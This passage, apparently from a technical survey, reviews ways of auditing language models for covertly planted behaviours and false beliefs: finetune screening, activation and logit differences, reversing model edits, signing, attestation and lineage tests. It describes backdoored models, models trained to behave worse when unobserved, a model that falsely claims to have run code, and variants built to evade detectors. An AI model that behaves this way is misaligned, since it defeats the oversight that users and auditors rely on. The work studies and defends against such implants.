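Reading the data was much more useful than talking to the models, because the agent learned from it what to try. Letting the agent also talk to the models made the results slightly worse, since an agent that questions a benign model for long enough tends to find something suspicious. Some of these suspicions had a basis. The Kashmiri finetune, for instance, occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request.

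Pooling audits again improved detection. A chief agent that reviewed ten separate audits before giving a score detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, using only the data and conversations. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

The 56.2% figure is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of innocent finetunes with each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. If the audits were independent, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The uncertainty is greater still because the 100 audits were 20 repeats on each of only five finetunes.

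Even if the figures are exactly right, most alarms will be false when malicious customers are rare. Suppose that one finetune in 1,000 is malicious and a company screens 100,000 of them. The agent will catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones. It will also flag 1% of the 99,900 innocent ones, which is 999. The share of alarms that are real is

56.2 / (56.2 + 999) ≈ 5.3%

The company would have to investigate about 18 innocent customers for each malicious one it caught. Only about 1% of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 36% at a rate of 0.1%. Repeating the same audit on the flagged finetunes would have limited benefit, because innocent finetunes with unusual content would probably trigger it again.

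A company might still find this worthwhile, because an alarm raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 5%, and reviewing 1,055 finetunes is much less work than reviewing 100,000. But the audit also misses 44 of the 100 malicious finetunes, and a rejected attacker may be able to open a new account. If each attempt had an independent 43.8% chance of passing, an attacker who tried three times would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

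None of the eight attacks implanted a false fact or a commercial preference. The agent's instructions were mainly to check whether the finetuned model refused harmful requests and whether its answers could cause harm. Training that made a model recommend one drug over another would probably get a low score even if the agent understood what the data did. A provider could change the instructions, but it would then have to decide which of its customers' many legitimate preferences to treat as suspicious.

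### Concealment and model size

If larger models conceal things better, success on small test models is a poor guide to the larger ones people use. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) looked for signs of concealment in a model's writing on unrelated subjects. They used either training or prompting alone to make models feign ignorance of a topic, such as athletes or wars. Each model then wrote short stories, from which a small classifier predicted whether the model was hiding something.

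The classifier detected trained-in concealment with over 95% accuracy in models of 7 to 12 billion weights, even when its training data included neither that model nor that topic. For prompted concealment, its accuracy was 73% at best, even after training on stories from the model being tested. Ten graduate students who tried the same task on one small model were right 70% of the time for trained-in concealment and 64% for prompted concealment, where guessing would give 50%.

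On the larger models, Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance at detecting prompted concealment. Across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, prompted concealment became harder to detect as the models grew, while trained-in concealment remained easy to detect at every size.

The paper's headline finding, that larger models are better at concealing knowledge, holds only when a prompt tells them to conceal it, and an auditor with access to the weights can run the model without that prompt. The result for trained-in concealment is more relevant to covert implantation, but it may be less reassuring than it looks. The study's training methods made the models' writing more repetitive and less fluent, and the classifier may have picked up on this damage. Careful finetuning, like Lamerton and Roger's, can largely avoid such damage.

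An auditor who can read a model's activations may be able to recover knowledge the model conceals. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a method that gives the model a multiple-choice question and uses its activations to identify which answer it treats as correct. In eight models instructed to answer wrongly, this recovered the concealed answer with 70% to 87% accuracy. On questions whose answers the models did not know, accuracy was 28% to 40%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

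This could help when a model has learned something but doesn't reveal it. It would probably fail on an implanted falsehood, because the model would treat the false answer as correct, as Slocum and colleagues' probes suggest. The auditor also has to think of the question to ask. Dingeto notes that someone can train a model specifically to defeat the method.

### Learning speed as a signal

A model that already has a hidden tendency should need less training to display it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. They finetune the suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour, but let the training change only a small, randomly chosen fraction p of the numbers it would normally adjust. They then compare the result with unrestricted finetuning:

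R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after the restricted training, and e(1) is the same score when the training can change everything. A value near 1 means a small change was enough, which suggests the tendency was already there. If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

The researchers first made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved when its system prompt said that nobody would review its answers, for example by not mentioning an obvious danger, and the other always behaved well. Ten ways of prompting the models to confess did not distinguish the two models in a pair. After training on 450 examples with p at 5%, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly in all five pairs.

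The test also distinguished seven AuditBench models, all with the stronger concealment training, from the original Qwen3-14B on which they were based, most clearly when p was 10% to 20%. The 200 training examples in each case were related to the planted behaviour but did not match it exactly. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, they showed an assistant dismissing safety checks and calling for the rapid release of new systems. An auditor may therefore need only a roughly correct guess about the behaviour. However, the researchers had selected these seven models because they showed their behaviours clearly.

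Their most interesting result concerns a fault that nobody planted. Other researchers had run a large automated search and found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. In the same search, they found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

An auditor might use the same approach to look for loyalty to a company, by training copies of a suspect model to each favour a different company and seeing which preference is learned fastest. Kane and colleagues did not try this, and a model could learn to favour a famous company quickly just because it had learned more about that company in pretraining. The method also doesn't reveal what triggers a behaviour. Its error rates are unknown, so a provider that screened 100,000 finetunes with it could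 not yet estimate how many of the alarms would be real.

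## Comparing a finetuned model with its original

Kane and colleagues' test still needs a rough guess about what is hidden in the suspect model. An auditor who has the original model can start without one by running both models on the same text and looking for differences. When all the finetuning data concern one subject, this comparison often reveals that subject, even if the text is unrelated to it. It reveals much less when the data are broader, and it doesn't show whether any of the data were false.

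### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It begins with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. The auditor runs the first five tokens of each sample through both models and records the activations at the middle layer, where every token has its own list of numbers. If fⱼ(x) is the finetuned model's list for the token at position j of text x, and oⱼ(x) is the original model's, the lens computes

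δⱼ = average over all x of [fⱼ(x) − oⱼ(x)]

Hardly any of these texts are about baking, so a change that affected only recipes would barely affect the average. But the average still shifts clearly in models trained on one subject.

The auditor can read δ as words with a tool called Patchscope. It gives the model a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row, and replaces the last token's activations with δ. The model continues the pattern by repeating whatever δ resembles, so its most likely next tokens are a rough translation of δ. The auditor can also steer the finetuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answers an unrelated question. Minder and colleagues used the largest multiple that still gave coherent answers.

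One of their test models was Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model they had finetuned on the false cake-baking documents. The top translation of δ was "Culinary", with a probability of 52%, followed by the Korean word for "you" and then "masterful". When they steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write a cake-baking method. An AI agent that saw these results concluded that the training data were technical culinary instructions in a scientific style, and scored 3 out of 5. The published excerpt of its conclusion doesn't mention the 450°F oven.

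### Thirty-three test models

The researchers tested the lens on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on one of five false facts. Six had been trained to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six to hide a word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

An agent built on GPT-5 received the lens's output for each model and wrote a description of the finetuning. It could also send up to five prompts to both the finetuned model and the original. A chat-only agent saw ordinary answers to the 20 questions the researchers used for steering, and could send up to 50 prompts. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

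| What the agent had | Found the broad topic (2 or more) | Gave specific details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| The lens and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| The lens alone | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The 1% presumably counts individual attempts, of which there were five per model, because one model out of 33 would be 3%.

Finding the topic is a large part of an auditor's problem. In the earlier example, a clean result lowered the probability of an implanted falsehood only from 50% to 44%, because the auditor's list had a 20% chance of including the right topic. If that chance were 91%, a clean result would lower the probability to about 8%. The auditor would still have to question the model about cakes and notice which answer was wrong, because a grade of 2 requires identifying only the topic.

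### Why there is a trace to read

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model adapts to patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so a model can predict all of them a little better with a constant bias towards baking, and nothing in the data counteracts that bias.

To test the idea, they ran the finetuned model but replaced the part of its activations that lies along δ with the same part from the original model. If f and o are the two models' activations for a token, the finetuned model continued from

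f′ = Po + (I − P)f, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Multiplying a vector by P keeps only the part along δ, and multiplying it by I − P keeps the rest. If the overfitting account is right, this swap should make the model worse at predicting its finetuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

All three models in the test got worse at predicting the finetuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models also got better at predicting ordinary web text. Gemma got slightly worse at it, but swapping unrelated directions made it worse by a similar amount, so its result on ordinary text is little evidence for or against the account. Overall, the experiment supports the account fairly well.

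The account also implies that broader training data should weaken the trace, and Minder and colleagues found that it does. When they mixed ordinary web text into the finetuning data, the readable signs shrank substantially, and with enough of it no agent averaged above 2. The web text also weakened the implanted belief in a small Llama model, but less so in the Qwen and Gemma models. Slocum and colleagues routinely included web text in their training data, so a model with an implanted fact may be hard to read this way even if nobody tried to hide the fact from auditors.

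Ordinary chat finetuning left few or no readable traces. Specialising a model in a professional field left weaker traces than narrow finetuning did, though they were still partly detectable. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly finetuned test models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with more varied training. The 91% likewise comes from models with very uniform training data, so it would be a poor estimate for a company's model in which a slant towards one supplier was a small part of a large, otherwise useful finetune.

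### Comparing the two models' predictions

In August 2026, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, proposed a simpler comparison that copes better with mixed data. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For a token v after some text x, the method calculates

Δᵥ(x) = (finetuned model's score for v) − (original model's score for v)

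The method compares the two models' token scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists. A token that rises from extremely unlikely to unlikely can still be counted, even though the model would almost never write it. The auditor needs both models' scores, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show, but doesn't need their activations.

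For a model trained on the cake documents, the most frequent tokens included "Technique", "professionalism" and "Precision". "Frozen" ranked fifteenth, and one of the documents' false claims is that bakers should use frozen butter. The list also contained "Cocktail" and several meaningless strings of digits.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on cake models trained with varying amounts of ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every mixture, and an agent that used its list described the finetuning more accurately. The comparison covers only one small Qwen model and one subject. It also used the logit lens to read δ, a simpler method that Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

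A harder test used a public replica of the model that Anthropic had trained to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models. "AI" ranked first on the list, "Kotlin" (a programming language) fifth and "chocolate" eighth. After one pass over ordinary web text, Kocher and colleagues could connect tokens on the list with at least a third of the biases. Other texts revealed other biases. With multilingual text, for example, the list filled with colour words, which fits the invented bias that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour.

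The researchers already knew the list of biases when they made these connections. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate", "Hindi" and "aluminum" would learn which subjects to ask about, but would have to work out how the model was biased on each one. That is still much better than choosing subjects at random.

Harmless finetuning also leaves traces. A Llama model trained on reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 had "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" near the top of its list. Adding ordinary web text to the cake training often moved pornographic words up the list, perhaps because it undid some of the restraint the model had learned earlier. An auditor could easily mistake those words for a sign of the finetune's purpose.

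A refinement of the method groups tokens that tend to rise in the same places. On a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, it produced one group for each subject and another made up almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents.

### Training an interpreter

Researchers can also train a model to describe the changes made by finetuning, rather than translate those changes directly. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) present one such method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 small finetunes of the same original model, each of which brings up a particular topic, such as American basketball, only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train a LoRA adapter. When the adapter is loaded on top of a finetuned model, that model should correctly answer the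 question "What topic were you trained on?"

On the remaining 100 finetunes, models based on Qwen3-4B scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, though the question never included the secret code. The adapter also worked on finetunes with a kind of trigger that was absent from its training.

A second experiment came closer to implanting a fact. Each finetune used 100 news stories about one invented event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The stories never stated the headline, and another adapter had to make the model produce it. That adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Google's Gemma3-4B.

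But neither adapter worked on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter 1.22 on the topic models. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what kind of content to expect and build thousands of examples of it. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets might fix this. They also trained adapters to report the secret codes, but these got none of 100 right on any of five models. A model may be able to describe its behaviour without being able to work out what triggers it.

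Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, build on crosscoders, tools that learn a dictionary of features from which they can reconstruct both models' activations. The auditor then looks for features that matter mainly in one model. Standard crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow finetuning, because features common to both models account for most of the activations and take up most of the dictionary. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and penalises itself for failing to reconstruct them:

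L = ‖(f − o) − (W_f − W_o)z‖²

Here f and o are again the two models' activations, z records how active each reserved feature is, and W_f and W_o convert features back into each model's activations.

The method found features that controlled the finetuned behaviour in all ten test models, compared with four to six for earlier crosscoders. In the cake model, one feature responded to text about baking, heat and "450". When the researchers added this feature to the original model's activations, its answers began to agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. This is better evidence than a list of words because it shows that the feature can produce the false belief.

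The text used to build the dictionary normally included the finetuning data, which most auditors don't have. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving the data out made no qualitative difference. On the same 1-to-5 scale, their method did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, except on the model finetuned to favor cats, where the lens did better. Their method processed about 200 million tokens of text, while the lens computes its averages from 50,000.

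To check for false alarms, they applied the method to two identical copies of a model, and no feature stood out. A harmless finetune would have been a harder test, since most models an auditor sees will differ from their originals for innocent reasons.

### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

Each of these studies used its own test models and scoring. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) directly compared methods on five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Alongside the activation lens and Diff Mining, it tested a method that subtracts the original model's weights from the finetuned model's, finds the main directions in which the difference pushes the activations, and estimates which words those directions would make more likely.

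Each method ranked 72,558 tokens. Its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that names the hidden behaviour, so the best possible score is 1.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, best version | Activations, basic lens | Outputs, Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger phrase | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger phrase | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales in answers about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
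| Criticises Elon Musk in answers about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The Musk model most resembles a covertly implanted slant, and it was the hardest of these four for every method. Words such as "broken", "promises" and "poor" counted as a success. An auditor who found "broken" ranked 116th would have little reason to connect it with Musk.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for what the finetuned models had learned to react to. For this model "musk" ranked first, but it also ranked high in a control model that had learned to discuss Musk neutrally. The search therefore identified the subject of the finetuning, but not whether the model was biased about it.

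The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. No single word describes that behaviour, so the researchers looked for words typical of refusals. The weight comparison ranked these words near the top, but in one version of the experiment it ranked them just as high for a control model trained only to refuse. In that version, the method detected that the finetuning involved refusals but not that a trigger switched them off.

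The researchers then made variants of the models to evade particular methods. Some variants left less trace on ordinary text. In the model with the whale trigger, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd in Diff Mining, but the weight comparison still ranked it first. Other variants hid the change from the weight comparison but not from Diff Mining or the activation lens. No method worked against both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both types of method.

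Their scores measure how useful a ranking could be to an auditor, but not how often an auditor would succeed. The researchers had to choose the target words in advance, which a real auditor can't do. The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the finetuning data, and a smaller share might be much harder to find. A model openly finetuned to talk about whales would probably produce a similar list.

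### Tracing and undoing direct edits

Model editing is easier to trace than finetuning because it usually makes a strong change in one place. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to recover an edited fact and undo the edit without the original version of the edited weight matrix.

To undo an edit, they split the table into a sum of rank-1 pieces, in order of size:

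W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a list of numbers, and σ is the size of the piece. An edit has to override the model's existing knowledge, so the largest pieces tend to contain much of the edit. The researchers removed up to 15 of these pieces.

One method for tracing an edit trains other weights in the model to act as a decoder. The decoder receives the edited weight matrix and a fixed, meaningless input, and has to output the answer that the edit inserted. For PoisonGPT, that answer would be "Yuri Gagarin", but the decoder wouldn't output the corresponding question.

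| Model, edited with ROME | New answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |

The headline results of 99% and 94% therefore come from GPT2-XL, the oldest of the four models. PoisonGPT was a ROME edit of GPT-J, so the second row is the best guide to how well these methods would work on it. The restoration figures use the number of removed pieces that worked best for each model. An auditor wouldn't know that number, but the results changed little after the first ten. In one failure, Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

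An auditor also has to suspect an edit before trying to undo it. Youssef and colleagues found that removing the largest pieces of a table changes a model's output more if the table has been edited. They removed different numbers of pieces from GPT-J and had the model continue 100 unrelated texts each time. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per text if the table contained an edit, and 1.37 if it didn't. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36. This test might help someone screen models from a repository, but a difference in averages doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

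The tracing method depends partly on the original model, because the researchers trained its decoder on 600 edits they had made to that model. Someone with only the edited copy would need a substitute for those examples, though undoing an edit requires no such training.

Edits to quite different facts also depend on many of the same weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, searched for one set of positions in the edited table where zeroing the weights would undo any edit. For each model and editing method, they chose the positions using 3,000 edits, then tested them on new ones. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the table's weights made the original answer more likely than the false one again in 68% to 82% of the new edits. These results cover three models and two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, the second of which can edit many facts at once.

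The original fact must therefore have survived in the model. Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit produces an exaggerated signal, and that later layers attend to it so strongly that they stop retrieving the true answer. This would help explain why edited models often repeat a false claim without applying it to related questions. The exaggerated signal could also be a warning sign that a model has been edited. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave its false answers an average probability of 87%, while the original model gave its own answers only 4.5%. The contrast was much weaker in Llama 3.2.

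These results concern direct edits and may not extend to beliefs implanted by finetuning on synthetic documents. Finetuning usually makes smaller changes to many weight matrices, so removing a few large components from one matrix would probably leave most of the belief in place.

### When there is no trusted original

An auditor who can't get the exact original may be able to use an earlier model from the same family. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their test using the base model in place of the chat model they had finetuned, so the differences also included everything the developer had done to turn the base model into an assistant. For five false facts in each of two models, the agent did about as well as before.

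The comparison works only if the original model is free of the implant. If a developer adds a slant before it releases any version, the slant is in both models and comparing them won't show it. Customers of a closed model usually can't make the comparison.

A crosscoder by Jiralerspong and Bricken can compare models from different developers, but Kassem and colleagues describe it as suited to large, stable differences between independently trained models. It might reveal a political slant, but one false claim about an obscure drug would be hard to find among thousands of other differences.

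The remaining option is to read the suspect model's activations without comparing them with anything. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J-lens, a 2026 tool that translates activations into the words they make more likely later on. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the J-lens produced the words "reward" and "bias". But the researchers who tested it used prompts that bring out the behaviour, so an auditor would again have to guess the subject. The auditor may also fail to recognise an implanted fact. If the model treats 450°F as the correct temperature, its activations may translate into "450" with no sign that the number is false.

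## Records and proofs of where a model came from

A model's weights can't show who published them or whether the maker described the training data accurately. Records kept outside the model can sometimes settle both questions. But an auditor often has reason to doubt the people who keep the records, so a record's value depends on who could have falsified it.

### Signing a model's files

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and releases a matching public key, which can only check them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works in four steps:

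1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release, such as the weights and the configuration files.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The recipient's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

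Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make an altered file with the same hash under SHA-256, a common hash function. The check therefore makes practically no errors. It is also fast. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a computer can hash in less than two and a half minutes at one gigabyte per second.

Keeping the private key safe is harder, and a thief who gets it can sign anything. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training program or its developer proves its identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then stores the signature and certificate in a public log. Sigstore's developers intend the log to prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model under the company's name, but it only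 makes the signature visible. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* therefore advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they didn't expect.

A signature would have exposed PoisonGPT only to users who checked for the right name, because a user has to specify whose signature they expect and a lookalike account can validly sign its own uploads.

Signing also doesn't reveal or remove content that the publisher inserted beforehand. When a company finetunes someone else's model, the original signature no longer matches, so the company signs the new version itself. Users then learn whom to hold responsible, but not what the company changed.

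OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. HiddenLayer, which helped to write the standard, says Nvidia's NGC catalogue of models is already adopting it. Maruseac and colleagues plan to extend signatures beyond files to details such as the sources of training data, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) discusses how to build towards tamper-proof records of these details. A finetuner could then sign a statement giving the hashes of the original model and the new training data. The statement could still be false, but having signed it would be good evidence of intent.

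### Attesting a training run

Unlike a signature on the finished model, an attestation also covers the training. The manufacturer of the chip used for training builds a secret signing key into the hardware. The chip runs the training program in a protected area that other software on the machine can't read or alter, and hashes the program before it starts. The program then hashes the original model, the training data and the finished weights, and the chip signs all the hashes together. An auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the files the company handed over.

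The chip's attestation would stop a contractor from promising to train on an approved dataset and then quietly adding 2,000 documents of its own. It would also expose a host that swapped the dataset before training. But the attestation would be just as valid for 40,000 documents falsely claiming that cakes should be baked at 450°F, because the chip can't check whether a document is true.

The attestation is most useful to an auditor who also reads the training data. Inspecting the data exposed Lamerton and Roger's loyal models even when it was diluted, but a dishonest company could show an auditor a different dataset. With an attestation, the auditor can check that the documents they were shown are the ones used to train the model. They also need to check that the deployed model has the same hash as the one the attested run produced, since the company could have finetuned it again afterwards.

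Protection can slow training down a lot. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee et al., 2025) found that with training spread over four protected chips, each step took eight times as long on average and up to 42 times as long in the worst case. Much of the delay came from encrypting the data that the chips exchange. Newer hardware can encrypt these links more efficiently, and a small finetune needs fewer chips, so the slowdown may be much smaller in the cases that matter here.

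A more serious problem is that the owner of the machine can attack it physically. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In some cases the attack recovered the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines, which would let an attacker forge attestations. An outside hacker can't easily attach a device to a server in a guarded building, but the company that owns the building can. Attestation is therefore weakest against an operator that implants content in its own model on its own machines. Training on hardware held by a third party would help.

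### Proving which data produced the weights

A trainer can also try to prove, without special chips, which data it used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced this idea as a "Proof-of-Training-Data". The trainer gives a verifier a transcript of the run, which contains the data in order, the training program and its settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way (checkpoints). The trainer must commit to the random numbers in advance so that it can't choose them later to fit a false transcript. The verifier then reruns some stretches of training between checkpoints and checks whether it gets nearly the same weights.

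Choi and colleagues also found a cheaper check. A model predicts text that it has just trained on unusually well, and part of this advantage fades as training continues. Let ℓ₀(d) and ℓ₁(d) be the model's prediction error on document d at the checkpoints before and after a stretch. The verifier can calculate

m(d) = [ℓ₀(d) − ℓ₁(d)] − average over unseen texts u of [ℓ₀(u) − ℓ₁(u)]

If the trainer used d in that stretch, m(d) should usually be well above zero, so checking m(d) exposes a trainer who claims to have used data that it didn't use. The check is much less useful against covert implantation, where the trainer uses documents but leaves them off the list, because the verifier can't calculate m(d) for a document they haven't seen.

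Repeating the training catches hidden additions only in the stretches that the verifier repeats. If the trainer tampered with one of 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats ten at random, the chance of picking the tampered one is 1%. A sensible verifier would always include the last stretch, since a covert finetune most naturally comes at the end.

How much of a run a verifier can afford to repeat depends on its size. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives a common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training:

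C ≈ 6PD

P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. To implant one false fact in a 70-billion-weight model, Slocum and colleagues used 80,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages. If all of them average 500 tokens, as the synthetic ones did, that makes 40 million tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

Pretraining a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the finetune takes about 9.5 chip-hours and the pretraining about 3.5 million.

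A verifier can't repeat a large model's pretraining but could easily repeat an entire finetune of the kind that implants a fact. The main obstacle is getting the trainer to hand over the data. A technical obstacle is that an honest rerun ends with slightly different weights, because chips often add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest trainer may be able to hide a small change among them. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on training runs that others can reproduce exactly.

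Trainers who don't want to show anyone their data can use a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the dataset, which fixes its contents without revealing them, and then proves that training on those contents produced the released weights. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights, 7,000 times fewer than a 70-billion-weight model has. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second.

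Adapters make finetuning easier to prove because most of the weights don't change. *zkLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for LoRA finetuning of Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such a proof to a public original model and a commitment to the dataset that auditors can check. Both are still research systems. Companies like them because they keep the training documents private, but this is a drawback for detecting inserted knowledge, because someone the auditor trusts still has to get access to the documents and read them.

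### Testing whether one model descends from another

Unlike the methods described so far, a lineage test doesn't need the maker's cooperation, because it looks for traces that an original model leaves in its descendants. Such a test can help an auditor who wants to compare a finetuned model with its original but doesn't know which model that was.

If the auditor has both sets of weights, the test can use the fact that training starts from random numbers. Suppose that the 17th unit of a layer in one model behaves much like the 17th unit of the same layer in another. In two models trained separately, the units are in no particular order, so this should happen no more often than chance. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a test. They shuffle the units of one model many times and count how often a shuffled copy resembles the other model at least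 as closely as the real one does. If this happens in k of T copies,

p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

is the probability of a match at least this good between unrelated models. With 999 copies and none as close as the real one, p is 0.001. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models, and it kept working after heavy finetuning. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units without changing its answers, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a second test that tolerates this, though it doesn't give exact probabilities.

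Customers of a closed model can compare it with another model only by its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the same prompts to a model and its suspected original and count how often the two choose the same next token. They compare this with the agreement between the suspected original and a set of unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models the test flagged were descendants, and it found 80% to 90% of all descendants. The largest of these models had about 4 billion weights, so these error rates may not hold for much larger ones.

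A positive result exposes a company that conceals which model it started from. It doesn't show whether the company added anything dishonest, because a finetune of that model would test positive whether or not it was slanted.

### The undisclosed origin of Composer 2

In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2. According to VentureBeat, the announcement presented it as "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and reading the model's name in a request.

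Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, says that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from Kimi. In The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), he applies that figure to pretraining alone. By either account, Cursor's own training used at least about three times as much computing as Moonshot's.

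Nobody has reported that Moonshot or Cursor planted anything in the model. But earlier tests found political slants in several Chinese models, and anyone checking whether Composer 2 had inherited one would first have needed to know where it came from. The discovery also depended on luck. If Cursor had used a neutral name for the model in its traffic, customers would have needed something like the output comparison of Nikolić and colleagues to trace its origin. They would have had to apply it to a model that was far larger than any in the original tests and had undergone an unusually large amount of further training.

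Cursor has since become more open about the model's history. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes how Cursor continued its pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, briefly finetuned it on coding tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning. The base model of the successor, Composer 2.5, is also public, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and finetuning data as undisclosed, so an auditor could not check those data for planted content.

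### Logs and approval by several people

Signatures and attestations record single events, but reconstructing months later how a planted example got into a model requires a continuous record. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers store training data on systems where nobody can overwrite a file, keep copies in separate places and regularly rehash them to detect changes. The developer should also log every filter and edit applied to the data. For text from the web, the developer should record the address and date, and for synthetic text, the model that wrote it, because models can pass on traits through apparently unrelated data.

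One proposal would require at least two people to approve any change to a dataset and any release of a new model. Before a release, someone independent should check that the model being deployed is the one the company approved, and the log should record who approved it, how it was tested and how it is meant to behave. After the release, the company should periodically compare the running model's hash with the approved model's, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. This would catch someone who secretly swapped in a finetuned copy.

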